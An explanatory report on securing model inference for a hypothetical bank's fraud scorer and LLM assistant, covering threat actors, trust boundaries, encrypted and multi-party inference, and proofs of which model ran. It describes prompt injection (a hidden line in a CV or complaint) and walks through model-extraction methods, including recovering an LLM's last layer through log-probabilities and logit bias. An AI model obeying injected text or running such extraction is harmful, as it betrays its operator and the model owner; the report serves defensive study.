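# Securing model inference in business systems, for large language models and traditional machine learning

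## How a business system queries a model, and who could interfere

Inference means running a trained machine-learning model on new input to get an output. Before that, during training, an algorithm uses examples to set the model's internal numbers, called weights. A company may train a model once a month and then run it millions of times a day. During inference, the model comes into contact with customers' data, outsiders' text and other companies' machines. Inference can leak the input, the training data or the model itself. Someone can also manipulate the model into giving a wrong answer, and inference can become slow, expensive or unavailable.

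Businesses run two broad types of model. A classical model, such as logistic regression or a set of decision trees, turns a fixed list of features (numbers and categories that describe a case) into a score or label. A large language model (LLM) reads and writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish predictive from generative AI, and note that predictive systems still made up most industrial applications.

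A hypothetical bank uses both kinds of model. It scores card payments for fraud with a classical model on its own servers, and it gives its staff an LLM assistant. An outside company, the provider, runs the assistant's model and answers requests to it. The parts of this example are based on systems that engineers have described in print.

### A payment gets a score

When a customer taps a card, the bank receives the amount, the currency, the type of shop and a few details of the device. Because that is too little to judge whether the payment is fraudulent, a preprocessing stage calculates other features from stored history, such as how many payments the card has made in the past hour and how far the shop is from the customer's home. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) presents a system at a European retail bank as representative. The system feeds 87 such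 features to 250 decision trees. Each tree tests up to six thresholds in turn and outputs a number. The model adds up the numbers and converts the sum into a probability of fraud. If the probability exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the payment or passes it to a human analyst, all within 200 milliseconds.

That bank handles about 4.2 million transactions a day, and about 0.08% of them, or roughly 3,400, are fraudulent. On test data, the model caught 83% of frauds, and 71% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. If those rates held in daily use, it would catch about 2,800 frauds a day and also stop about 1,100 honest payments.

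Preprocessing can take as long as the model does. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the payments company Ant International, fetching a customer's history typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and the model service averages about 47. A separate component then combines the model's score with business rules to reach a decision. *FeatInsight* (2025) describes a feature-management system that computes more than 784 features for one large bank in under 20 milliseconds. The store of customer histories needs as much protection as the model, because it holds far more about customers than any single payment message, and anyone who can alter it can alter scores without changing the model.

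### An analyst asks the assistant a question

An analyst reviewing a blocked payment pastes the customer's complaint into the assistant and asks what reply the bank's rules allow. The application first looks up relevant company documents to add to the prompt, a step called retrieval. It finds them by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. The bank has already computed an embedding for every passage in its rulebook. The application computes one for the question and selects the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. It then puts those passages in the prompt, along with the bank's standing instructions, the complaint and the question.

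The prompt then passes through a gateway, the software at the entrance to a network service, which checks who is calling and limits use. From there it can go straight to the provider, but many companies place a router in between, a service that accepts requests through one interface and can pass them to any of several providers. Developers use routers to manage keys, cut costs and switch models when one fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). As Xie, Wu and colleagues describe in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router checks the caller's credential, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, relays the answer and counts the tokens. The customer's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider, so the prompt and answer exist in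 plain text on the router's machine.

At the provider, another gateway checks the credential, meters the request for billing and passes it to the serving software. *LLM-Emu* (2026) places this software between the web interface and the code that drives the graphics processors. The software admits and schedules requests, manages memory, and groups requests into batches to keep the processors busy. Requests in the same batch may come from different tenants, which are customers who share the same serving hardware and software.

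The model works in two phases, as *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) explains. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, decode, it produces the rest one token at a time. Every new token depends on intermediate results, known as keys and values, for all the tokens before it. The KV cache stores these results so that the server doesn't have to process the same text twice. The server can keep the cache after a conversation ends and reuse the stored part when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. According to *Tutti* (2026), this cuts the cost per token by up to about 90%. Several running copies of a model may also share one cache, as *PTStore (Prefix Tensor Store)* (2026) describes. The bank's assistant benefits from this reuse because it opens every prompt with the same standing instructions.

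At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one token. Some interfaces also return the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, which expose much more about the model than the chosen words do. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69, and a sentence's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

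The answer returns by the same route. The analyst may simply read it. If the assistant is an agent (an LLM that can use tools), the application may act on the answer by looking up an account or sending an email.

Every stage can leave a record, and the bank needs some of these records. Mestre and colleagues note that compliance staff require tamper-evident logs of blocking decisions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises more extensive logging for LLMs, enough to spot an attack early and potentially including the full input and output. Such a log would also hold another copy of any confidential information that staff have typed.

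### What needs protecting, and from whom

The bank's input data are its payment records and whatever staff paste into the assistant. Its company documents are in the retrieval store. The training data need protection because the fraud model was trained on real customers' payments, and its answers may reveal some of that data. The model's weights need protection both as property and because a thief with a copy can test payments on it privately until one passes.

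Correct output is harder to pin down. For LLM services, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies, offer a definition of what they call service integrity. For every request x, the outputs of the system that actually answers, S(x), must have nearly the same probability distribution as those of the model in the contract, M*(x):

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

Here D is an agreed measure of distance between distributions, and ε allows for the small differences that batching and hardware cause even when the provider is honest. The bill must also match the published price of the tokens consumed. A customer who sees only individual answers cannot check either condition.

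Interference can also affect availability and cost. European Union rules require banks in the euro area to complete instant transfers within ten seconds, at any hour (*KONTOGRAPH*, 2026). If a bank's scoring model stalls, the bank must either let payments through unscored or refuse them. Interference with an LLM may also increase the business's bill, since providers charge by the token.

| Who might interfere | Position | Example at the bank |
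|---|---|---|
| Querying user | Sends inputs and observes answers | A fraudster varies card and device until a payment passes |
| Author of outside content | Writes text that ends up in a prompt | A customer hides instructions in a complaint |
| Another tenant | Shares the provider's serving hardware | A stranger times requests to guess at the bank's cached prompts |
| Network observer | Watches encrypted traffic | An eavesdropper infers a topic from packet sizes |
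| Provider or router | Handles prompts and answers in plain text | An employee reads prompts, or a router substitutes a cheaper model |
| Software supplier | Provides code or model files | A crafted model file runs hostile code on the bank's server |

A user needs no special access to interfere with a model, and can learn from its answers even if they are only yes or no. Han and colleagues describe a fraudster who, after a refusal, changed the card but kept the device and internet address. After a second refusal, the fraudster changed both the card and the device. The third attempt went through, 120 seconds after the first.

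Even when a provider is honest as a company, someone inside it could interfere. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to LLM systems, includes insiders at the cloud company or the developer who have the privileges to read sensitive data or change the model. Attackers differ in knowledge as well as position. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack black-box when the attacker can do little more than send queries, and white-box when the attacker knows the full system, including its defences.

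A trust boundary is any point where data passes between parties who cannot rely on each other. Zhou and colleagues identify five in an LLM service: between the caller and the interface, between tenants, between the more and less trusted parts of a single prompt, between customer and provider, and between the provider and its suppliers. A bank has no outside tenants or provider to worry about if it runs its fraud model on its own machines, but it does have a provider if it buys its scores from another company. Stripe's *How we built it*, from about 2023, describes one such scoring service, which evaluates more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds.

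### Four arrangements

Where the model runs decides which of these parties the bank has to trust.

| Arrangement | Who runs the hardware | Who can read prompts | What the bank takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own hardware | The bank | The bank's staff, and other software on the machine | The model file and serving software |
| Private cloud | A cloud company, in an environment the bank controls or audits | The bank, and possibly insiders at the cloud company | The cloud company's isolation of that environment |
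| Provider's interface | The provider | The bank and the provider | Storage of data, separation of tenants, identity of the model, the bill |
| Router or reseller | The provider, with the router's machines in between | The bank, the router and the provider | All that a provider's interface requires, plus faithful relaying by the router |

Running a model on the organisation's own hardware excludes the most outsiders, but does not by itself keep prompts private. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examines LLMs on consumers' own computers and considers three adversaries: an ordinary program under the same user account, another authorised client of the model, and the supplier of a malformed model file. Prompts may remain in memory or on disk after the model has answered. A bank's servers are better guarded than a home computer, but a model shared by many internal applications has the same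 security boundaries. Running the largest models is also expensive, and few organisations have the processors and engineers to do it.

Private clouds are common in finance, healthcare and government, according to Zhou and colleagues. Some add a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that hides data and code from the machine's owner while they are in use.

When the bank uses a provider's interface, it sends the provider the text itself. It may negotiate zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider promises not to store prompts and responses after answering a request. That promise does not cover a router, so the bank needs a separate one from the router's operator. A router can also alter or replace the provider's answer, and Xie and colleagues point out that the customer cannot tell whether it has done so. This matters a good deal when software acts on the answer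 without anyone reading it.

### What the two families share

Every answer from a trained model reveals a little about the model and its training data. Fraud scorers and LLMs are therefore both at risk of model extraction, in which an attacker copies all or part of a model by querying it and studying the answers. They are also at risk of membership inference, in which an attacker works out from the answers whether a given record was in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on both kinds of model by whether they target availability, integrity or privacy. For generative models, they add a fourth category, misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

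Attackers manipulate classical models and LLMs in different ways. Evasion means changing an input so that a classical model misjudges it. A fraudster may well find an amount that slips under a threshold, but the amount field holds only a number, which can't act as an instruction to ignore the other 86 features. An LLM has no such fields. It receives instructions and data together as a single run of tokens and predicts what comes next. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text an LLM will read so that it follows them instead of its user or operator. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line of text telling the model to approve the application. Database engineers could completely fix a similar flaw because a database can treat a value strictly as a value. David C doubts that LLMs will ever get an equally complete fix.

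A set of decision trees computes each score independently and takes any history it needs as input features. An LLM server, by contrast, keeps state between requests and shares it across tenants, so one tenant's traffic can change how quickly another's prompt runs. This makes response time a side channel, a way for information to leak other than through the model's answer.

Newer fraud models share features with both LLMs and classical models. Ant International's model is a neural network of about 7 billion parameters, built on the same transformer design as LLMs. In a four-month trial, it cut the loss rate by 37.88% compared with boosted decision trees. It still takes in structured payment records and returns a score, so its exposure to injected instructions is like that of classical models.

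### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every attack within its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Such proofs are scarce in machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the widely used algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, the strongest kind, so the evidence for most defences comes from tests. Laboratory experiments can show that an attack is possible, or that a defence withstood the attacks the researchers tried, on a system they controlled. Benchmarks and audits make it possible to compare products under fixed conditions.

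To find out what providers actually run, researchers have to measure live services, and the results go out of date as those services change. Contracts, court orders and regulations establish what a provider must or may do with data, but not what its systems actually do. Testers can detect leaks in the field by planting canary credentials (passwords or keys that no legitimate system uses) and watching for attempts to use them. If nobody uses a planted credential, the data may still have leaked to someone who never tried it. Case reports document real harm but don't show how common it is. Surveys can estimate that, but only from what respondents noticed and chose to report.

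Researchers have so far tested attacks under more realistic conditions than defences. In the review by Zhou and colleagues, 45 of 70 attack and measurement studies (64.3%) included a service in commercial use, compared with 15 of 50 studies of defences (30%). Of 20 defences meant to keep a model to its proper behaviour, only five had been fully tested against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Seven had been partially tested and eight had not been tested this way at all.

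## What cryptographic proofs guarantee about data the provider computes on

A contract can limit what a provider does with the bank's prompts, but the provider's machines normally need the plain text to produce an answer. Two cryptographic methods remove that need. With homomorphic encryption, the bank encrypts its input, the provider computes on the encrypted numbers, and only the bank can decrypt the result. With secure multi-party computation, the bank splits its input into pieces that reveal nothing individually and gives them to separate servers, which compute the answer together. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audited 62 systems that apply such methods to transformers, the neural-network design behind LLMs. Of these, 24 use multi-party computation, 17 use homomorphic encryption and 19 combine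 the two.

### Computing on split numbers

Suppose the bank wants two servers to multiply 7 by 3 without either learning the 7. All arithmetic is modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits. The bank picks a random number, say 58, and sends it to the first server. It sends 49 to the second, because 58 + 49 = 107, which leaves 7. Each server multiplies its share by 3. The first gets 174 and keeps 74, and the second gets 147 and keeps 47. The bank adds 74 and 47 to get 121, and keeps 21.

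The server holding 49 learns nothing about the input. If the input is 7, the first share is 58; if it is 8, the first share is 59, and so on, and all of these first shares were equally likely. This guarantee is information-theoretic, meaning it holds however much computing power the server has. Real systems use a larger modulus. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses 2^64 and reserves 18 bits for fractions.

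Additions and multiplications by known weights take little work because each server does them without communicating with the others. Multiplying two secret numbers takes more work. If x is split into x₁ + x₂ and y into y₁ + y₂, the product contains x₁y₂, and neither server has both factors. LLMs constantly multiply numbers derived from one part of the prompt by numbers derived from another, and both are secret. PUMA divides each secret into three shares and gives each of three servers two of them. Together, the servers can then compute every cross term, but each must send one message per multiplication.

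Comparisons are harder still. Whether the input is below 50 depends on the sum of the shares, which neither server may see. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, handle this with a mask r, a random number that a dealer chooses in advance. The servers reveal only the masked input, m = x + r. If r is 58, the input 7 becomes 65. Let t be the last two digits of r + 50, here 8. The input is below 50 exactly when an odd number of these statements are true:

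- m < t
- m < r
- r + 50 ≥ 100

For the input 7, only the last statement is true, so the answer is yes. For the input 60, m = 18 and the last two statements are true, so the answer is no. The servers have to evaluate the statements without learning r, and even the answer stays split between them. The dealer gives them special single-use keys for this.

Softmax, the step in which an LLM turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, combines several slow operations. PUMA's servers find the largest score by repeated comparison, subtract it from every score, take the exponential of each result and divide each exponential by their sum. They approximate the exponential of x by (1 + x/32)^32, which needs one division by 32 and five squarings, and set it to zero when x is below −14. For x = −1 this gives 0.362 instead of 0.368. Such errors did little harm in tests on three text-classification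 tasks, where PUMA's scores differed from those of the unprotected models by at most 0.011.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. Most of the recent systems for LLMs use CKKS, a scheme that packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and lets the server add, multiply and rearrange them. A ciphertext can go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server must refresh it in a slow operation called bootstrapping.

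CKKS cannot directly compare numbers, divide them or take exponentials, so designers replace these steps with polynomials, which use only additions and multiplications. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built THEMIS, an open-source system that runs an LLM on encrypted prompts, explain that a polynomial covering a wider range of inputs needs a higher degree for the same accuracy, which means more multiplications and therefore more computation. LLMs produce a few values far larger than the rest, and these widen the range that the polynomials must cover. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, reduced these large values by putting a fixed public prefix before the prompt and by transforming the weights in advance so that large values spread over many positions. Fan and colleagues adopt both measures and set the ranges from sample texts. They add safety margins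 because an unusual prompt could still produce values outside a range, which could make the result wrong.

The provider can also leave the steps that are hard to do on encrypted data to the customer. In a design documented by the encryption company Zama, the server multiplies encrypted data by the model's weights, and the customer's machine does the rest. Data has to cross the network at every layer with such a multiplication, about 2.2 megabytes per token for one model and 18 for another.

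### What the proofs assume

To prove that the computation reveals nothing about the prompt to a server, Ma and colleagues describe a simulator, a program that gets only the server's own shares and some public facts, such as the number of comparisons. The simulator fabricates a record of all the data that would be available to the server, and they show that no efficient test can tell this record from a real one. Since the simulator never had the prompt, the real record does not help recover it. For homomorphic encryption, the proof relies on ring learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

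Multi-party computation also depends on the servers not colluding. Anyone who obtains both shares, 58 and 49, can add them to recover the original value. PUMA's guarantee holds if an adversary controls no more than one of its three servers, so a bank would need operators with no reason to pool their shares. Ideally, the operators would also have different administrators and software, because an intruder who got into two of the servers could recover the data. Homomorphic encryption avoids this assumption because only the customer holds the decryption key.

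Most of the proofs also assume that every party follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn from the data it sees. Das and colleagues found this assumption in 55 of their 62 systems. Four allowed for a party that deviates, and three were unclear. The assumption is reasonable when a provider intends to follow the protocol but worries that an employee might look at the data. It is poorly suited to a provider that might not run the full computation it promised, because homomorphic encryption does not guarantee that the server did the right computation, as Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) note in *Confidential LLM Inference*.

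Of the 62 systems, 49 protect both the customer's input and the provider's weights. The system by Fan and colleagues protects only the input. They treat prompt length and running time as public, and exclude side channels and denial of service from their threat model. Zhou and colleagues reviewed cryptographic and hardware protections against providers and found none that a customer, such as a bank, could adopt on its own.

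### Why a fraud scorer is easier than an LLM

A logistic regression on the 87 features of the bank's fraud model would multiply each feature by a known weight and add the results. Only the last step, converting the sum into a probability, is hard to do on encrypted data, and the bank can do that after decryption. A provider could therefore compute the sum on encrypted data without bootstrapping.

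The model's 250 decision trees would be harder, because they consist of comparisons. A tree that checks a payment against six thresholds in turn can contain 63 thresholds in all. The simplest way to hide which branch a payment took is to evaluate every threshold in every tree, which takes up to 15,750 comparisons per payment. An LLM needs many more nonlinear operations. Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each applies a nonlinear function called SiLU to 14,336 numbers for every token. That is about 459,000 evaluations per token, not counting softmax.

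Timings of small neural networks give some idea of what is feasible. With one graphics processor per server, FuseFSS ran BERT-tiny, a very small text classifier, on a 128-token input in 43 milliseconds, which would fit within the 200 milliseconds the bank allows for a payment. BERT-base, a larger classifier, took 1.15 seconds, and Ma and colleagues project 3.4 seconds if the servers communicate over a local network and 9.9 over a long-distance one. Neither network is a fraud scorer, so the argument that the bank's tree models are feasible relies on counting their operations. That argument is stronger for multi-party computation than for homomorphic encryption. Chrapek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even simple image recognition took minutes under homomorphic encryption, which is now too pessimistic. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running BERT-base in 15 seconds on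 one Nvidia H100 processor and 4.9 seconds on eight, but both times are still too long for a card payment.

### Costs from 2022 to 2026

Iron, one of the first systems for transformers, ran models with up to 340 million parameters in 2022. A year later, PUMA ran LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on three servers with a terabyte of memory each. Dong and colleagues put its speed at around five minutes per token, but in their detailed results, the first token after an eight-token prompt took 200 seconds and the second took another 164.

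Some later systems are faster than PUMA and others are slower, but their developers measured them under different conditions. Das and colleagues compiled published performance figures for three: SIGMA, which relies on a dealer as FuseFSS does; BumbleBee, which combines both methods and needs no third party; and NEXUS, which uses only homomorphic encryption. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) and *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) focus on generating text under homomorphic encryption.

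| System | Model | Time | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | LLaMA-7B | 164 s per further token | Three servers | Dong and colleagues |
| SIGMA (2024) | 7 to 13 billion parameters | 23–38 s per token | Excludes preparing and delivering 255–419 GB of keys | Das and colleagues |
| BumbleBee (2025) | 7 to 13 billion parameters | 832 s per token | Two parties, ordinary processors | Das and colleagues |
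| NEXUS (2025) | 7 to 13 billion parameters | 52 s per token | Averaged over 32 simultaneous requests; about 28 minutes for one alone | Das and colleagues |
| Cachemir (2026) | Llama-3-8B | Under 100 s per token | Graphics processor | Yu and colleagues |
| FuseFSS (2026) | LLaMA-7B | 5.6–8.9 s per pass | Inputs of 16 to 64 tokens; excludes preparing and delivering 69–134 GB of keys | Ma and colleagues |
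| TurboFHE (2026) | Llama-3-8B | 85 s on one processor, 22 s on eight | Reads a 128-token prompt; generates no text | You and colleagues |
| AR-HE (2026) | GPT-2 small | 544 s per token | Server works alone until the reply is complete | Kanpak and Unat |

FuseFSS has the lowest time for a 7-billion-parameter model, but only because timing starts after the servers have received their keys. Sending the 69 to 134 gigabytes of keys over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second link takes one to two minutes, more than ten times as long as the computation. The servers could stockpile keys overnight, but every pass uses up a set. FuseFSS is also only 9% to 22% faster than SIGMA, not several times faster as the table might suggest. When Ma and colleagues ran SIGMA on their own machines with the same short inputs, it took 6.1 to 10.9 seconds.

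Such mismatches are common. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 possible pairs of systems and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable, because one paper had reimplemented the other's system. Cryptographic improvements contributed to the reported gains in 49 of the 62 papers, but always alongside a change in the model, the hardware or the way resource use was counted.

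The time needed to process a prompt under homomorphic encryption has fallen quickly. In September 2026, Fan et al. took 366 seconds for 128 tokens on a single H100. Two months later, You et al. took 95 seconds on the same type of processor. On eight processors of another type, they came close to the 20 seconds that Park et al. had reported with a specially tuned program.

Generating a reply is slower than classification because each token requires another pass through the model. Yu and colleagues' *Cachemir* reduces the work by keeping the KV cache encrypted. At its upper limit of 100 seconds per token, a reply of 100 tokens would take almost three hours. *CryptoGen* (2026), which combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing, also reuses an encrypted cache and cuts the time per token by a factor of 4.4 to 7.6 compared with systems designed for classification.

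In most homomorphic systems, the customer's machine must decrypt the result for each token, choose the token and send it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat move this step to the server, which chooses the token under encryption. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 model far smaller than those businesses use today, their method takes 4,630 seconds to read the prompt and then 544 seconds per token.

Researchers disagree about which part of the computation is the bottleneck. Das and colleagues describe softmax and similar steps as the main source of overhead, and most designers have concentrated on them. In larger models, the supposedly fast multiplications by weights also take up much of the time because there are so many of them. *MOAI* (2026) reports that in one encrypted layer of Llama-3-8B, the three largest weight multiplications take 18 seconds and SiLU takes 0.8. In FuseFSS, better protocols cut the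 share of time spent on softmax and similar steps in BERT-base from 56% to 42%. Further work on those steps alone will therefore bring diminishing gains.

Since 2024, the largest model that any audited system has run under full cryptographic protection has had 13 billion parameters, while public models have passed a trillion. Das and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model would take from about two minutes to several hours per token with this protection, depending on the method. Without protection, it takes tens of milliseconds. SIGMA's method would need 1.4 terabytes of keys for one token. Trusted execution environments are much faster, but they require trust in the hardware. In tests by Chrapek and colleagues, they reduced throughput on H100 processors by 4% to 8%.

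So neither method is currently usable for the bank's assistant. The bank could use them for a short classification or a simple score if the provider offered them and the bank could accept a delay of seconds.

### Proving which model ran

Zero-knowledge proofs of inference address the risk that the provider runs a cheaper model than the one in the contract. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that binds it to those weights without revealing them. When it returns an output, it also supplies a proof that the committed model produced that output from the given input.

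Checking such a proof can take far less work than running the model. For example, to check a claimed matrix product C = AB, a verifier can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. A wrong C is very unlikely to pass. For matrices with n rows and n columns, the check takes about 3n² multiplications, while the usual way of computing the product takes n³. Proof systems apply related random checks to committed numbers, so the verifier never sees the weights.

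Producing the proof is the slow part. The 2024 system zkLLM needs up to 15 minutes per proof for models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is too long for an analyst waiting for a reply. Proofs might still be useful for audits. If the provider had to commit to all its answers first, an auditor could demand proofs for a random few and would probably catch a provider that often substituted a cheaper model.

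These proofs don't hide the prompt from the provider, which runs the model on plain text to build them. They show only that the answer came from the weights the provider committed to. If those weights are secret, someone the bank trusts must confirm that they belong to the advertised model. A proof would be just as valid for a model with a hidden flaw, and it has no bearing on whether the provider keeps a copy of the conversation.

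### What lies outside the proofs

Even when every assumption holds, the customer receives the same answer an unprotected model would give, and that answer can leak information. Dong and colleagues state that PUMA cannot defend against attacks based on the results of inference. They point to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on the influence of any one training record, as a separate remedy. A fraudster who keeps trying payments until one passes learns as much from a score computed under encryption as from one computed without it.

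Encryption does not protect against manipulated inputs either. If a customer hides instructions in a complaint, the bank encrypts them along with the rest, and the model processes them as usual. Encryption also prevents the provider from reading prompts to look for abuse. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest access controls, rate limits and checks on the output where an authorised party may see it. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) proposes a filter that checks encrypted prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. Like a filter for plain text, it can miss attacks it does not recognise.

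The bank's own systems hold the text before encryption and after decryption. An intruder on the analyst's computer can read both, and so can anyone with access to a log that stores them. With homomorphic encryption, the bank also has to guard the decryption key. Anyone who steals it can read any past requests and answers whose ciphertexts the provider, or someone watching the network, has kept.

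## Laboratory experiments on what a model's answers give away

Even when inference is encrypted, anyone who collects enough of a model's answers can try to infer its weights or training examples. Researchers have tested these attacks mainly on models they trained themselves, and sometimes on commercial services.

### Solving for a classical model's weights

A logistic regression with two features, x₁ and x₂, computes the sum b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts it into a probability p. The conversion is easy to undo, because the sum equals the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). An attacker who doesn't know b (the bias), w₁ or w₂ can find all three with three queries.

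| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The attacker now has the whole model and can compute its answers without querying it. For the input (1, 1), the sum is 1.5 and the probability is 0.818. A logistic regression with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so copying one that used the fraud model's 87 features would take 88 queries, even if the bank had trained it on millions of payments.

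Research on extracting models from commercial services largely goes back to a 2016 paper by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then attacked them using only the query interface. Copying an Amazon model that predicted people's incomes took 1,485 queries, 149 seconds and about 15 cents. They used some of the queries to work out how Amazon sorted numerical values into ranges before applying the weights. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

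Decision trees need a different method because they contain thresholds instead of a formula to solve. Each path through a tree ends in a leaf with a fixed answer and confidence score, and a distinctive score identifies the leaf. The attacker varies one feature at a time. When the score changes, the input has crossed a threshold, which the attacker locates by repeatedly halving the interval between the values on either side. Tramèr and colleagues copied a BigML credit-risk tree with 26 leaves this way.

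They also tried attacks that use only the predicted label, such as "block" or "pass". These took far more queries.

| Model copied | Interface returned | Queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Probability | 41 on average | 100% |
| Logistic regression | Label only | 827 on average | Over 99% |
| Decision tree with 26 leaves | Label and confidence | 1,150 | 100% |
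| Small neural network | Probabilities | 5,410 on average | Over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | Label only | 108,200 on average | 98–99% |

The bank's fraud model is a harder target than any of these. It adds up the outputs of 250 trees, so a change in the score does not show which tree caused it. Tramèr and colleagues did not test such combinations of trees, but suspected that an attacker would get only a coarse approximation. A fraudster also learns only whether a payment passed, and cannot set most of the 87 features directly because the bank calculates them from stored history. Hundreds of trial payments would be expensive and conspicuous. A shop or partner company that receives the raw scores is much better placed to copy the model, and might have a reason to if the bank charges for each score.

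### Recovering the last layer of an LLM

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of a commercial LLM. Nobody has published a way to solve for all the weights of a large one. An LLM converts a prompt into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than h. For example, the first LLaMA models had 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

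Suppose the model's width, h, were 1 and the vocabulary had three tokens, with weights 2, −1 and 3. The logits for any prompt would then be a multiple of (2, −1, 3). An attacker who got (4, −2, 6) for one prompt and (1, −0.5, 1.5) for another could infer that h is 1 because the lists are proportional. The attacker would also learn the weights, apart from an overall scale that more queries cannot determine. With a larger h, every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same h basic lists. The attacker collects lists until each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones, and h is the number of lists needed to reach that point. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, this method gave 2,047.

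Commercial interfaces did not return logits, but OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues boosted four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a fixed reference token. A log-probability is a logit minus an amount that is the same for every token in the same answer, so that amount cancels out when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another. Correcting for the known boost then gives the difference between the original logits, and the attacker can repeat this for the rest of the vocabulary.

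With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the last layers of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. OpenAI confirmed the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048. For one version of GPT-3.5, they recovered the width for about $200 and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000, but did not extract it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of GPT-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

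OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding log-probabilities would not have been enough, because an attacker who can still set biases can adjust them until a different token becomes the most likely. This takes about 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. Replacing biases with a list of forbidden tokens would prevent the attack, but it would hurt customers who use biases to steer a model's output.

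Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm in the theft of one layer, and no obvious way to extend the method to the others. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the full list of probabilities can identify which LLM produced an answer and reveal some kinds of update, so withholding it also leaves honest customers with one fewer way to check what the provider is running.

### Training an imitator

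A company can copy a rival model's capabilities without having the rival's weights by collecting the model's answers and training its own model to produce similar ones, a method called distillation. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. Distillation produces a different network that behaves like the original on some tasks, so a copy can be more or less successful.

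*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction methods. Each used 1,000 queries to train a model with 8 billion parameters on the answers of one with 70 billion. The copies' average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning ranged from 55.8% to 61.1%. The smaller model could already answer many of these questions before training, so the scores are more useful for comparing the methods than for measuring how much each one extracted. The method that trained only on the extracted answers, without the surrounding text, came within 0.1 percentage points of the highest accuracy but produced the text least like the original's. Raising the number of queries to 10,000 lowered accuracy for two of the four methods tested and made the output less like the original's for three.

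A serious competitor would probably train its copy further. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested antidistillation sampling, a defence that alters the original model's answers so that they make poor training material. The defence appeared to work right after distillation. They then trained the copies with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. After that, copies trained on lightly or moderately altered answers did almost as well as a copy trained on unaltered ones. Even light alteration cut the original model's performance by 10%, which few paying customers would accept.

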